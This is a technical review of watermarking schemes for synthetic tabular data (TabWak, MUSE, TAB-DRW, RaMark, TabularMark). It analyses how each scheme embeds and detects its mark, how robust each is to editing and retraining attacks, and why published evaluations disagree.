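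The scores in the last two columns are harder to believe. Replacing three columns with unmarked values can't strengthen a mark, yet it raised the score on four of the five datasets, and noise more than doubled the score on Adult. This is probably because the detector compares edited tables with unedited, unmarked ones. If an edit pushes the recovered noise in the same direction in many rows, many pairs will match whether or not the table is marked. Ruling this out would require making the same edits to unmarked tables, and the paper doesn't report such a test. The high scores after column replacement and noise are therefore weak evidence that the mark survived.

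*MUSE* reports a similarly odd result for TabWak, whose detection rate fell and then rose as attacks on the Shoppers and Beijing datasets became stronger. According to the paper, the cause may be the unstable search for the decoder's input.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on the large noise numbers that the valid-bit rule depends on. The attacker, who has access to the generator's internal models but not the key, may change each numerical value by up to 20%. The score fell from 25.3 to 7.4 on Magic and from 7.9 to 2.2 on Diabetes. It stayed above 20 only on Shoppers and Adult.

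TabWak's score barely fell on any dataset after an attack that estimates the starting noise and generates the table again from it. The new rows start from nearly the same noise, so they keep its matching signs. The green-interval mark by He and colleagues scored close to zero after the same attack because the new rows had new decimals.

### MUSE and the choice between candidates

MUSE avoids inversion by carrying the watermark in a property of the finished row. For each row to be released, the generator produces m candidates. MUSE hashes the values in a few columns of each candidate together with the secret key, and uses the result to give the candidate a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and discards the rest. *RINTAW* (Fang, 2025), a workshop paper by MUSE's lead author, describes a related scheme that also derives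 its scores from column values.

To detect the mark, the owner recomputes the score of every row in the suspicious table. About half the rows in an unmarked table score 1. In a marked table, a row scores 0 only if all m candidates scored 0, so the expected share of rows that score 1 is 1 − 0.5^m.

| Candidates per row | Rows that score 1 | Expected z-score for 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmarked) | 50% | 0 |
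| 2 | 75% | 15.8 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 23.7 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 27.7 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 31.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from adding a second candidate. With two candidates and 5,000 rows, the expected score is 35.4, and Zhao and colleagues measured 35.3 on Magic and 34.4 on Default. Their score on Adult was only 14.8, probably because many Adult rows have the same values in the columns that MUSE hashes. Two candidates with the same values in those columns get the same score, so MUSE cannot pick a higher-scoring one.

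The preprint of *MUSE* also shows how to choose m. For a table of N rows, the chance that an unmarked table outscores a marked one is at most

exp(−N(0.5 − 0.5^m)² / 2).

Two candidates are enough to keep this chance below 0.01% for tables of 300 rows or more, and four are enough for 100 rows. The paper calls this chance the false positive rate, but it is closer to one minus the AUC because it compares two tables. For an ordinary false positive rate of 0.01%, the threshold is a z-score of about 3.7. A marked table of 300 rows would score about 8.7, so it could lose more than half its score to edits and usually still be detected. The bound assumes an unedited table, so an owner who expects heavy editing should use more rows or candidates than it requires.

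The paper also argues that scores of 0 and 1 work better than scores spread evenly between them, and reports a z-score of 7.3 for 0/1 scores and 5.0 for evenly spread ones. However, its formula uses the standard deviation of 0/1 scores for both. Evenly spread scores vary less by chance, and correcting for this would raise their z-score to about 8.7, so the comparison doesn't show that 0/1 scores are better.

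### How many columns to hash

If MUSE hashed only one column, it would favour particular values. Suppose that column records sex and is evenly split. Half of all keys would give both categories the same score, so tables made with those keys would carry no mark. With the other half, one category would score higher and make up 75% of the marked table.

Hashing more columns together makes repeated combinations rarer and the choice more random. In tests with 100 Adult rows, going from one column to seven raised the z-score from 5.0 to 8.7. A quality score based on how hard the rows are to tell from real ones rose from 0.544 to 0.995. But each extra column is another place where an edit can change the hash, so *MUSE* uses three.

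MUSE ranks each value against the other values in its column, then picks the three columns where the row ranks lowest, in the middle and highest. These columns differ from row to row, so an attacker can't remove the mark by guessing one fixed set. MUSE can optionally skip marking when a combination of values has appeared before. This raised the quality score with three columns from 0.883 to 0.940 but lowered the z-score from 7.3 to 4.8.

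The final version of *MUSE* reports 84–88% less distortion than the best competing schemes, but much of that advantage may come from the sampler rather than the watermark. The preprint combined MUSE with a faster sampler than DDIM, which TabWak needs, and reported quality scores on the Adult dataset of 0.883 for MUSE and 0.713 for TabWak. When Zhao and colleagues used DDIM for both, MUSE scored 0.599 and TabWak scored 0.604, compared with 0.611 for unmarked data.

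### When a column changes or disappears

Any edit to one of the three hashed values, however small, gives the detector a new score that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the row no longer carries any signal.

MUSE must group numbers somehow before hashing them, although the preprint doesn't describe this step. Otherwise even slight noise would change nearly every hash in a table of continuous numbers. When Zhao and colleagues added noise to the Magic dataset, MUSE's score fell from 35.3 to 16.0. Reducing numerical columns to ten levels was more harmful on Drybean, where the score fell from 31.4 to 1.9.

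Changes to the other columns can also matter, because they can alter which columns rank lowest, in the middle or highest. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of all cells, MUSE kept 38% to 62% of its score, which is what we would expect if each row's score depended on about five to nine cells instead of three.

A missing column causes the same problem in every row. In *MUSE*'s own tests on 500 Adult rows, MUSE matched or beat TabWak under row shuffling, row deletion, cell deletion and changes of up to 20% in numerical values. It did worse than TabWak under column deletion, which the paper attributes to the loss of columns used to compute the score.

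Zhao and colleagues' comparison of five schemes shows how differently the two marks respond to column deletion.

| Dataset | TabWak, before and after | Share kept | MUSE, before and after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drybean | 17.5 → 0.0 | 0% | 31.4 → 7.8 | 25% |
| Shoppers | 10.5 → 3.3 | 32% | 28.8 → 11.4 | 39% |
| Magic | 19.8 → 13.2 | 67% | 35.3 → 7.2 | 20% |
| Adult | 15.7 → 11.3 | 72% | 14.8 → 6.3 | 42% |
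| Default | 23.7 → 18.4 | 77% | 34.4 → 11.4 | 33% |

MUSE loses more than half its score everywhere but remains detectable with 5,000 rows. With 1,000 rows, its score on the Adult dataset would be about 2.8, below the 3.1 threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

TabWak keeps at least two-thirds of its score on three datasets because each noise number influences the whole row, so the remaining columns still contain some information about it. It fails completely on Drybean, possibly because that dataset's columns are closely related. They describe the size and shape of the same bean, so randomly replacing one measurement can produce a bean that the generator would never make, with no sensible starting noise that inversion could recover. Replacing single cells on Drybean did similar damage, lowering TabWak's score from 17.5 to 2.9.

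The final version of MUSE should cope better with missing columns. According to a summary of the paper, it hashes every column separately and averages the results. If someone replaces three of 15 columns, the other 12 still contribute, so about 80% of the signal should remain. With a single hash of three randomly chosen columns, all three would be intact in only 48% of rows. Quality is lower, however, with a score of 0.790 on Adult compared with 0.883 for the single hash. Zhao and colleagues cite the preprint, so their results probably don't apply to the final version.

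### What each scheme costs

TabWak barely slows table generation, but detection is slow. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured on a data-centre GPU, a million Adult rows would take about eight hours. The inversion doesn't depend on the key, though, so an owner can run it once and then try many keys on the same table.

MUSE's detector needs about 0.2 seconds per 1,000 rows on an ordinary processor. The extra work is in generation, since releasing 10,000 rows with two candidates each means generating 20,000. Zhao and colleagues put the time to generate 1,000 rows at about two seconds, so this is practical for tables, but it would take much more computation for images or video.

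The schemes also differ in when they need the generator. TabWak's detector uses the original encoder, decoder and diffusion model, so the company has to keep them for as long as it wants to recognise old tables, and an outside auditor would need access to them. MUSE needs a generator only to supply the candidates, and it can also mark a finished table by keeping one row from each group. Its detector needs only the key and enough information about each column to rank the values.

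Both schemes were designed to show that a mark is present, not to carry a payload like the one TabWak carried when it failed in tests by Xia and colleagues. Marking every row also doesn't protect against the retraining attack that Che and colleagues studied.

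## Marks spread across columns or the whole distribution

A little noise can erase a mark in a number's decimals, and changing one value can change a hash of three columns. Two schemes store the mark in relations between columns, so that it doesn't depend on any single value. TAB-DRW, by Zhao and colleagues, adjusts combinations of all the marked values in a row. RaMark, by Che and colleagues, adds a faint wave to the whole table.

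### How TAB-DRW embeds its mark

TAB-DRW first puts the columns on a common scale. It applies the Yeo–Johnson transformation, an adjustable curve that makes lopsided columns more symmetric, then rescales each column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Both steps are reversible.

It then applies a discrete Fourier transform to each row, as if the values were successive samples of a sound. The transform turns p values into p coefficients, each of which is a weighted sum of all the values. The coefficients are complex numbers, and TAB-DRW stores the mark in the signs of their imaginary parts. For a row x₀, …, xₚ₋₁, the imaginary part of coefficient t is

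Im(yₜ) = −(1/√p) Σ xₙ sin(2πtn/p).

Because some coefficients mirror others, a row has only m = (p−1)/2 signs to set, rounded down.

With three columns there is one sign, and the imaginary part is (x₂ − x₁)/2. Suppose a customer's rescaled age is x₁ = 0.3 and their rescaled spending is x₂ = 0.5, which gives 0.1. If the key requires a negative sign, changing 0.1 to −0.1 would swap the two values. By default the scheme also halves the size, to −0.05, so the values become 0.45 and 0.35. The mark is stored in which value is larger, so noise can remove it only by reversing their order.

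Under the full rule, the scheme replaces Im(yₜ) with −δ·Im(yₜ) if the sign disagrees with the key bit and Im(yₜ) is among the smallest fraction γ of imaginary parts in its row. All other coefficients stay the same. Zhao and colleagues set both γ and δ to 0.5. Half the signs match by chance and the scheme corrects about half of the rest, so about 75% match in a marked table. With N rows, the expected z-score is γ√(mN).

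Finally, the scheme reverses the transformations and rounds values in whole-number and categorical columns to valid entries. Rounding undoes some of the changes, which lowered the z-score from 15.2 to 12.8 on 1,000 rows of the Adult census table.

### Key bits from a row's rank

The detector needs the signs each row should have, which TAB-DRW derives from the row's rank. The secret key selects half of the columns. The scheme adds up each row's rescaled values in those columns, ranks the rows by this sum, and divides the ranking into equal bins. All rows in a bin get the same key bits. With thirteen columns, there are six signs and eight bins.

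| Bin | Key bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 10 10 |
| 2 | 10 10 01 |
| 3 | 10 01 01 |
| 4 | 10 01 10 |
| 5 | 01 01 10 |
| 6 | 01 01 01 |
| 7 | 01 10 01 |
| 8 | 01 10 10 |

Neighbouring bins differ in only one pair of bits, so when noise pushes a row into the next bin, four of its six bits stay correct. A hashed virtual key would instead give the row entirely new bits.

The two wrong bits reduce the benefit of the overlap because they turn matches into mismatches. A row with six matches would drop to four and exceed chance by one match instead of three. If a row has only four signs, the two right bits and the two wrong ones cancel out, and the row contributes nothing on average.

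TAB-DRW sets only two to four signs per row in four of the five test datasets. Much of its stability on those datasets must come from having few bins, since only rows near a bin boundary can cross it. With four bins, independent columns and noise of a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly 8% of rows would change bins.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They tried a version that needs many more bins but in which neighbouring bins differ in only one bit. Before any attack, it scored 57.7 on the Drybean dataset, compared with 85.1 for the standard version. Embedding the mark slightly changes the sums that determine the ranks, so narrow bins lose some rows.

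Ranks also depend on which other rows are in the table. Random deletion removes about the same share of rows from every bin and hardly changes a row's relative rank, but adding or removing some kinds of rows more than others does change it. When Zhao and colleagues resampled the Magic dataset to balance its classes, TAB-DRW's score fell from 61.4 to 37.6. The green-interval scheme and MUSE, which don't rank whole rows, lost at most 5% of their scores.

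### The theorem on noise

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower limit on the expected score after someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the rescaled values:

expected z ≥ γ√(mN) × [1 − I(σ) − I(σ/δ)].

I(s) is an upper limit on the chance that noise flips a sign. For uncorrelated, normally distributed columns, it equals s/(2√(1+s²)). The second term, I(σ/δ), applies to the coefficients the scheme changed. Halving their size makes them easier to flip back.

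Their worked example has 1,000 rows and 11 columns, so m = 5. Without noise, the expected score is 0.5 × √5,000 = 35.4.

| Noise (σ) | I(σ) | I(σ/δ) | Lower limit on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 9.8% | 30.1 |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 35.4% | 14.9 |
| 1.0 | 35.4% | 44.7% | 7.0 |

Noise as large as the data's natural variation would still leave a score of 7. In a related calculation in the paper, with σ = 0.5, about 440 rows are enough to detect 99% of marked tables at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

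Two simplifications make these figures somewhat too high. The proof assumes the changed coefficients are of ordinary size, but the scheme picks the smallest ones, which noise flips most easily. If exactly half the coefficients are eligible for change, a rough correction gives scores of about 29, 12 and 7. The proof also ignores rows that change bins, which would remove about another tenth of the signal at σ = 0.1.

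### Measured losses from noise and replaced columns

The comparison of five schemes under ten attacks gives TAB-DRW's average z-scores on tables of 5,000 rows.

| Dataset | No edit | Noise, 10% of each value | Noise, 10% of the standard deviation | Two columns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 29.6 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| Magic | 61.4 | 46.2 | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| Shoppers | 40.7 | 39.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
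| Default | 35.8 | 30.0 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| Drybean | 85.1 | 31.1 | 58.5 | 42.8 |

All of these scores are far above the usual thresholds, whereas the first kind of noise reduced the green-interval scheme's scores to zero or close to it. But noise at σ = 0.1 lowered the scores by between 20% (on Adult) and 49% (on Shoppers), more than the 15% the worked example allows for.

Correlated columns probably explain part of the gap. If two columns are nearly equal, the difference between them is small and noise easily reverses its sign. The general form of the theorem allows for correlation, but the worked example assumes uncorrelated columns. Skewed columns may also contribute, because the Yeo–Johnson curve can magnify noise where most values lie close together.

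The "column deletion" attack fills two columns with unmarked values. Replacing a marked column affects every sign in the row, because each coefficient combines all the marked columns. Only 28% of the score survived on Magic, compared with 60% on Adult and 70% on Default. Adult and Default probably did better because the mark covers only 6 of Adult's 15 columns and 8 of Default's 24, so the attack often hit unmarked columns.

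Removing a column outright would cause a further problem that this test doesn't cover. The weights in the Fourier transform depend on the number of columns, so the owner would have to notice that the column was missing and fill it in before running the detector.

### Informed attackers and multiple keys

Zhao and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, which try to disturb either the ranking, by deleting rows selectively, or the signs. With 5,000 rows, no average score fell below 15. Selective deletion was still more harmful than random deletion. With half the rows selectively deleted, Magic kept 46% of its score, compared with the 71% expected after random deletion. At its strongest, the attack on the signs reduced the average of four data-quality measures by 0.03 to 0.04.

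These tests used a version of TAB-DRW in which the key also sets the order of the columns before the transform. Different keys therefore produce different weighted sums, so an owner could give each buyer a separate key. In tests with five keys, the wrong key flagged a marked table in at most 0.7% of trials, far above the rate of about one in a billion expected at a threshold of z = 6. The highest rate occurred on Adult, whose six marked columns have only 720 possible orders, so tables with few marked columns support fewer distinguishable keys.

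### RaMark's hidden wave

RaMark uses two secret weighted sums of the numerical columns, u and v. Suppose the company sorts its customers by u, groups them into narrow bins, and averages v within each bin. In an unmarked table, the averages may drift up or down, but they don't rise and fall regularly at a frequency that the company chose in advance. In a marked table, they tend to follow the curve

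v = sin(2πωu),

where ω is the secret frequency.

To find the wave, the detector computes the spectrum of the averages, which shows how strongly they oscillate at each frequency. Che and colleagues use a Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a spectrum designed for unevenly spaced measurements, because some bins may be empty. A marked table's spectrum has a peak at ω. The detector's score is one minus the estimated chance that random noise would produce a peak at least as high.

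The owner embeds the wave while a diffusion model generates the table. At each denoising step, the model predicts an average position for the next, less noisy version of a row, and RaMark shifts that position slightly to bring v closer to the curve. A strength setting controls the size of the shift, and a stronger wave makes the table less useful. The extra calculation added 7% to the generation time for a table of house prices and 10% for a table of particle-physics data. Detection takes a fraction of a second and doesn't need the generator.

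Deleting rows leaves fewer points but doesn't move the wave, because a row's bin depends only on its own values. At a typical setting, the house-price table had about 91 rows per bin. Deleting half of them at random makes each bin's average about 1.4 times as noisy, but doesn't change its expected value or its place along the curve. In TAB-DRW, by contrast, selective deletion can change the ranks of the remaining rows.

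Inserting unmarked rows flattens the wave. If someone doubles the table by adding unmarked rows with the same spread over the bins, the wave becomes half as high, but the averages also become less noisy. The ratio of wave height to noise therefore falls by a factor of about 1.4, as in the square-root rule.

Noise is more harmful because it moves rows along the wave as well as up and down. Shifting u by a tenth of a wavelength leaves about 82% of the wave's height, and shifting it by a quarter leaves 29%. The same calculation applies to green intervals, but a wave in a combination of columns can be much wider than an interval of 1/2,000 of a standard deviation.

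### Training a new generator on the marked table

Che and colleagues designed RaMark for an especially severe attack, in which the attacker trains a new generator on the marked table and releases only that generator's output. This removes every original row, along with its primary key, its decimals and the noise from which the first generator made it. A mark can survive only if the new generator learns it as one of the patterns in the data.

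Researchers call a mark that survives this process radioactive. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) defines the property for images. A second model is trained on a first model's marked output, and the mark is radioactive if a detector can find it in the second model's output without access to the training images. *BitMark* (2025) reports that after a second model was fine-tuned on marked images, the detector recognised 99.7% of that model's output at a false positive rate of 1%. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a mark that passes into a language model only through the numerical scores it receives in training.

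Che and colleagues tested RaMark and seven earlier schemes on the house-price and particle-physics tables, within their one-point limit on lost utility. The attacker used one of four generators. TabDDPM and TabDiff are diffusion models, CTAB-GAN+ learns by competing against a network that tries to spot fake rows, and TVAE learns to compress rows and rebuild them. For each table, the detector tried all 100,000 registered keys and kept the highest score.

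RaMark did much better than the seven earlier schemes, whose detection AUCs were all between 0.50 and 0.60. In the table below, utility is the prediction score of a model trained on the fresh data. For comparison, the score was 0.704 for the marked physics table and 0.610 for the marked house-price table.

| New generator | Utility, physics | RaMark's AUC, physics | Utility, house prices | RaMark's AUC, house prices |
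|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.685 | 1.00 | 0.598 | 1.00 |
| TabDiff | 0.680 | 0.98 | 0.590 | 0.98 |
| CTAB-GAN+ | 0.639 | 0.82 | 0.481 | 0.80 |
| TVAE | 0.605 | 0.79 | 0.470 | 0.79 |

TAB-DRW wasn't among the seven schemes, but Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on it to test whether someone could forge the mark by training a new generator on marked tables. They therefore counted low scores as a success, though the same scores are a failure for an owner whose table has been copied this way.

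With 5,000 rows from the new generator, TAB-DRW's average z-score was between 1.3 and 2.2 on Adult, Shoppers and Default, 3.8 on Magic and 4.1 on Drybean. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 74% of the Magic tables and 79% of the Drybean tables, but at most 13% of the tables from any other dataset. Magic and Drybean consist mainly of continuous columns. Their scores roughly doubled between 1,000 and 5,000 rows, so a weak signal survived and would be easier to detect in larger tables.

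These results also help interpret RaMark's lower AUCs. TAB-DRW's scores on Default correspond to an AUC of about 0.81, yet its detector caught only 3% of those tables at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The two tests differ in other ways, but an AUC of 0.8 may be of little use to an owner who wants to accuse someone.

### Why most marks disappear in retraining

Real generators are more likely to learn a broad wave like RaMark's than a pattern of green intervals, because they smooth over fine detail, much as noise does. Che and colleagues explain the difference by saying that earlier marks remain external to the data's distribution, while RaMark's wave is part of it. This distinction is too sharp, because green intervals also shape the distribution. Nearly every marked value falls in one, and a perfect generator would reproduce that pattern.

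The strength of the pattern seems to matter too. PKF, an earlier scheme that inspired RaMark's detector, also hides a sine wave in a secret combination of columns, but its AUC after retraining was only 0.50 to 0.52. Che and colleagues attribute this to the weak correlations it adds. RaMark may therefore do better largely because guiding the generator lets it embed a stronger wave within the same limit on lost utility.

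### Whether useful data must keep the mark

Che and colleagues go further and argue that an attacker can't remove the wave without making the data less useful. They reason that the attacked table must stay close to the marked one to remain useful, which keeps their waves close too, so the detector will still find the peak.

Two theorems support the second step. One shows that similar tables produce similar sequences of bin averages, provided the bins contain enough rows. The other limits the chance that the height of the peak changes by ε or more:

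chance ≤ 4 exp(−ℓε²/C₁) + C₂W/ε.

Here ℓ is the number of bins, and W is the distance between the two sequences, measured by how far the values in one must move to match the other. C₁ and C₂ depend on the range and variance of the averages.

This limit is too loose to explain the experiments. At a typical setting, the physics table had about 708 bins and the house-price table 142. With the paper's value of C₁, the first term is above 3 for any possible change in the peak. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem rules nothing out for tables of this size. It would become informative only with many more bins.

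The first step of the argument has a more basic gap, because being close to the marked table is not the same as being useful. The prediction score comes from a test on real data, which don't contain the wave, so learning the wave doesn't improve a model's score.

A table can be highly useful without the mark. The owner's unmarked table is an example, though the attacker doesn't have it. It has no wave, and it is about as useful as the marked table because the 1% budget ensures that marking barely reduces utility. A smaller budget makes the wave matter even less to the user.

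A broader measure of utility, such as the query tests by Xia and colleagues, would restrict the attacker more. A crude attempt to flatten the wave could fail these tests even if prediction scores hardly changed. But these tests also compare the data with the original table, which has no wave. Removing the mark would itself reduce utility only if users needed the pattern the owner had added, and then the mark would no longer be a harmless addition.

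The experiments support the weaker claim that an attacker without the key can't tell the wave from the real patterns in the data, and that a generator that copies those patterns well tends to copy the wave too. Across the four generators, utility and AUC fell together, but that could be because poor generators lose all kinds of detail. The result doesn't show that a generator designed to ignore faint oscillations would lose utility.

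RaMark also works only on continuous columns and needs at least two of them, so it doesn't suit tables such as Adult and Default. Like the paired-column scheme by Ngo and colleagues, it leaves the categorical columns of a mixed table unmarked.

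## Why tests of table watermarks disagree

Xia and colleagues added 5% noise to tables marked with TabularMark and still identified the right buyer in nearly every trial. When Zhao and colleagues added noise, TabularMark's score fell to zero on three of their five datasets. The two groups also got different results for TabWak. Xia and colleagues never identified the buyer with it, even from an untouched table. Zhao and colleagues got z-scores from 10 to 24 on untouched tables of 5,000 rows, which leaves no doubt that the mark was present. Both sets of results can be correct, because the two groups tested different versions of each scheme and measured different things.

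### Two versions of TabularMark

TabularMark divides the range of possible changes to a value into narrow strips and hides its signal in the strips where the changes fall. Noise much wider than a strip erases the signal. Zhao and colleagues used 500 strips between −25 and 25, so each strip was 0.1 wide. They marked the first numerical column of each dataset, which in the Adult census table is age. The ages have a standard deviation of about 14 years, so noise of 10% of a standard deviation is 1.4 years, or 14 strips. Noise of 5%, the strength used in the other paper, would still be seven strips wide, so this version of TabularMark would probably have failed both tests.

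Xia and colleagues instead scaled the changes to the column, altering 15% of its cells by random amounts whose standard deviation was 20% of the column's. In their view, the mark survived because these large changes overwhelmed the attacker's noise. But large changes don't help if the strips are narrow, so the strips must also have been wide. The paper doesn't give the number of strips, but a rough calculation for the Electric dataset suggests there were at most a dozen.

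So an owner who expects noise can set TabularMark up to withstand it, at the price of a higher risk of false positives.

Che and colleagues tested a third version, which marked several columns separately and used a vote across them to decide whether the table was marked. Voting discards some evidence. Suppose seven columns each have an expected z-score of 2. Pooling them would give an expected z-score of 5.3, and a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 99% of marked tables. A majority vote with the same false positive rate would catch about 89%.

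### TabWak with and without a payload

TabWak was designed to show that a mark is present. To make it carry 32 bits, Xia and colleagues cut each row's noise into segments and put one bit in each segment. Each bit then has about 1/32 of the evidence, which divides its z-score by √32, or about 5.7.

That makes a payload harder to read, but it doesn't explain a score of 0.00. Both papers use the Shoppers dataset, where Zhao and colleagues measured a z-score of 10.4 with 5,000 rows. The table in the payload test had 11,097 rows, which should raise the z-score to about 15.5, or 2.7 per bit. Each bit would then be wrong about 0.3% of the time, and the owner, who allows up to three wrong bits, would almost always identify the buyer. Even if a 0 were stored as the absence of the pattern, which halves the margin, the owner would still identify the buyer about 70% of the time.

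Something else must have gone wrong, and an uneven signal is a plausible cause. If half the segments held no readable signal, each of their 16 bits would have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the chance of at most three errors among them would be about 1%. A test for presence adds up all the evidence, regardless of where it lies.

The payload version also appeared to harm data quality much more. On Shoppers, the average mismatch between synthetic and real columns rose from 0.020 without a watermark to 0.080 with TabWak. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the complex patterns that 32 bits require, but results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sampler is responsible.

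Generating an unmarked Shoppers table with DDIM, the sampler TabWak needs, instead of TabSyn's own sampler lowered the column-similarity score from 0.985 to 0.919. Adding the watermark lowered it only slightly further, to 0.916, so nearly all of the loss probably came from the sampler.

The published TabWak scores raise a separate problem. Zhao and colleagues ran the official code and could not match them on most datasets.

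| Dataset | Published z-score | Re-run z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 22.9 | 23.6 |
| Magic | 25.3 | 19.8 |
| Adult | 28.5 | 15.7 |
| Shoppers | 34.5 | 10.4 |

They trace the gap to the detector's unreliable search for the decoder's input. The official code saves the correct input when it generates the table, and using that saved input brought the scores close to the published ones. The *MUSE* preprint reported a similar shortcut in the same code, so two groups have found the problem, although both were promoting rival schemes.

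Che and colleagues, by contrast, write that the code for all seven schemes they compared reproduced the published trends. This is compatible with the failed re-run if they used TabWak's code with its saved input, but they don't say whether they did.

### The same names for different edits

The attack definitions differ as much as the schemes do.

| | TableMark tests | TAB-DRW tests | RaMark tests |
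|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5% of the value or of the column's standard deviation, whichever is smaller | 10% or 20% of the value; separately, 10% or 20% of the standard deviation | Uniform, with one limit for all values |
| Changed categories | 5% of cells, random valid values | 10% or 20% of cells, values from other rows | None |
| Row deletion | 5% | 10% or 20% | Varying share |
| Column deletion | None | Two or three columns, refilled with unmarked values | Up to half the columns, removed |
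| Row insertion | 5%, copies of existing rows | None | Varying share, new rows |
| Reported result | Share of trials that identify the right buyer | Average z-score | AUC after trying 100,000 keys |

Suppose a customer spends $5,000 a year, and the spending column has a standard deviation of $2,000. The TableMark tests would add noise with a standard deviation of $100. The milder settings in the TAB-DRW tests would add noise with a standard deviation of $500 under one rule and $200 under the other. The definition of noise in the RaMark tests sets one limit for every column and doesn't mention rescaling. Taken literally, a limit of 0.5 would barely change a column of dollar amounts but would drown out the values in a column of proportions.

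Ngo and colleagues also test noise and deletion, but they report p-values, so their results don't line up with any of the three.

### What an insertion test inserts

The earlier example of 5,000 carriers shows that a mark in individual rows withstands duplicated rows much better than added unmarked rows. Doubling the table with unmarked rows lowers the z-score from 14.1 to 10.0, while doubling it by copying every row raises the score to 20.0. Copying every row of an unmarked table also makes its score vary 1.4 times as much, so the higher score is not stronger evidence of a mark, but the copies haven't weakened the evidence either.

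TableMark stores bits in the relative sizes of clusters. At the 5% strength that Xia and colleagues tested, it makes little difference whether the added rows are copies or new. With clusters of 104 and 96 rows, copying 5% of the rows reverses the size order about 0.3% of the time, while adding 5% new rows, split evenly on average, reverses it about 0.6% of the time. If the table doubles, copying every row can't reverse the order, but adding the same number of new rows does so about 29% of the time.

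Genuine unmarked records could do more harm. Suppose the clusters originally had 96 and 104 rows, and the owner changed them to 104 and 96 to store a bit. Adding 200 records that follow the original pattern would bring both clusters to about 200 rows, and reading the bit would then be no better than guessing.

Che and colleagues insert new rows that dilute a mark, as a proper insertion test should. But they draw each value separately from around its column's average, so the rows don't preserve relations between columns and might include a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The new rows also concentrate in the middle of the data. In a table like Electric, 5% insertion means 450 rows, and if those fell into 30 clusters, each would gain 15 rows on average. A typical cluster there has about 35 rows, so this could reverse many pairs. Neither paper reports this test for TableMark.

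Zhao and colleagues' closest test to insertion is a resampling attack that copies rows from rare classes but also drops rows from common ones. None of the three papers tests the most ordinary kind of insertion, in which a buyer adds real, unmarked records to a marked table.

### Measuring both sides in lost utility

An owner can usually make a mark more robust by changing the data more, so a comparison means little unless every scheme does about the same damage. Che and colleagues control for this by limiting the loss in prediction score to one point. The score varied by up to 1.3 points between marked tables, so the limit is meaningful only as an average. Over their 50 tables, that average is uncertain by at most 0.2 points.

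They measure attacks the same way, by the prediction score lost. This is more informative than the share of cells or rows changed, as the utility figures from Xia and colleagues show. Their measure was the average error of counting queries that match about 20% of the rows. On the Phishing dataset, changing 5% of the categories raised this error from 6.0% to 18.9%, while deleting 5% of the rows left it at 6.0% once the counts were scaled up. On the Beijing dataset, changing 5% of the categories had no effect on the error, but 5% noise raised it from 5.9% to 9.7%.

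The result of a test can still depend on which utility measure it uses. On the Phishing dataset, changing the categories tripled the error of those queries but widened the prediction gap only from 0.008 to 0.011.

This also explains why the two groups disagree about whether retraining a generator is a realistic attack. Xia and colleagues dismissed it because it caused a loss of more than 30%, but that figure is relative. On their three classification datasets, the prediction gap grew by only 0.004 to 0.012, which is little damage by the measure that Che and colleagues use.

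### Thresholds and many keys

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. Zhao and colleagues report that TabWak's detector caught 4% of marked Shoppers tables with 1,000 rows. They used a threshold of z = 6, which gives a false positive rate of about one in a billion, because it separated the schemes more clearly. The marked tables scored 4.07 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.06. At a threshold of 3.1, which gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same detector would have caught about 83% of them.

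Fixing the rate in advance also requires measuring what unmarked tables score. For TAB-DRW on Adult, the theoretical average is 1.00 matching signs per row in unmarked data, but Zhao and colleagues measured 0.86. If the test used the theoretical average, an unmarked table of 5,000 rows would score about −14. On Shoppers, the measured average was 2.03 instead of 2.00. The effect of a constant bias on the score grows with the square root of the table's size, so an unmarked table of 50,000 rows would score almost 7. Zhao and colleagues avoid this error by using the measured averages, but those come from one generator, and unmarked tables from another source may have different averages.

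Trying many keys on one table creates another source of false matches. If each wrong key passes with probability α, and the keys behave independently, the chance that at least one of K keys passes is

1 − (1−α)^K.

| Keys tried | Chance of a false match at z = 3.1 | Threshold for an overall rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.8 |
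| 100,000 | practically 100% | 5.6 |

A strong mark can tolerate the higher thresholds, but a weak one loses much of its margin. The same applies to payloads. With 100,000 buyers and a 32-bit payload, the formula from Xia and colleagues shows that the owner can accept at most one wrong bit if the false positive rate is to stay below 0.1%.

Che and colleagues count settings that reach a RaMark detection score of 0.98 as working well. But if the estimate is accurate, about 2,000 out of 100,000 keys would reach that score on an unmarked table. Their main experiments allow for this by taking the highest score over all keys for both marked and unmarked tables.

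The calculation covers unmarked tables. A table that carries another buyer's mark can produce more false matches, because the keys may be related. In the five-key tests of TAB-DRW by Zhao and colleagues, 15 of 100,000 checks against a wrong key passed. At that average rate, comparing a leaked table with 999 wrong keys would produce at least one false match about 14% of the time. An owner who accuses only the buyer with the highest score would usually still be right.

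### Random edits and informed attackers

Most of these tests edit rows and cells at random, which is a suitable way to simulate accidental damage but gives only a lower limit on the harm a deliberate attacker could do. The three papers include few adaptive attacks, and those attacks don't allow a comparison between schemes.

Xia and colleagues applied their targeted deletion to every scheme, but they designed it to disrupt the cluster sizes that TableMark relies on. TabularMark's mark lies in individual cells, so for that scheme the attack is just an uneven form of row deletion. TabularMark's perfect score on Beijing in that test is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

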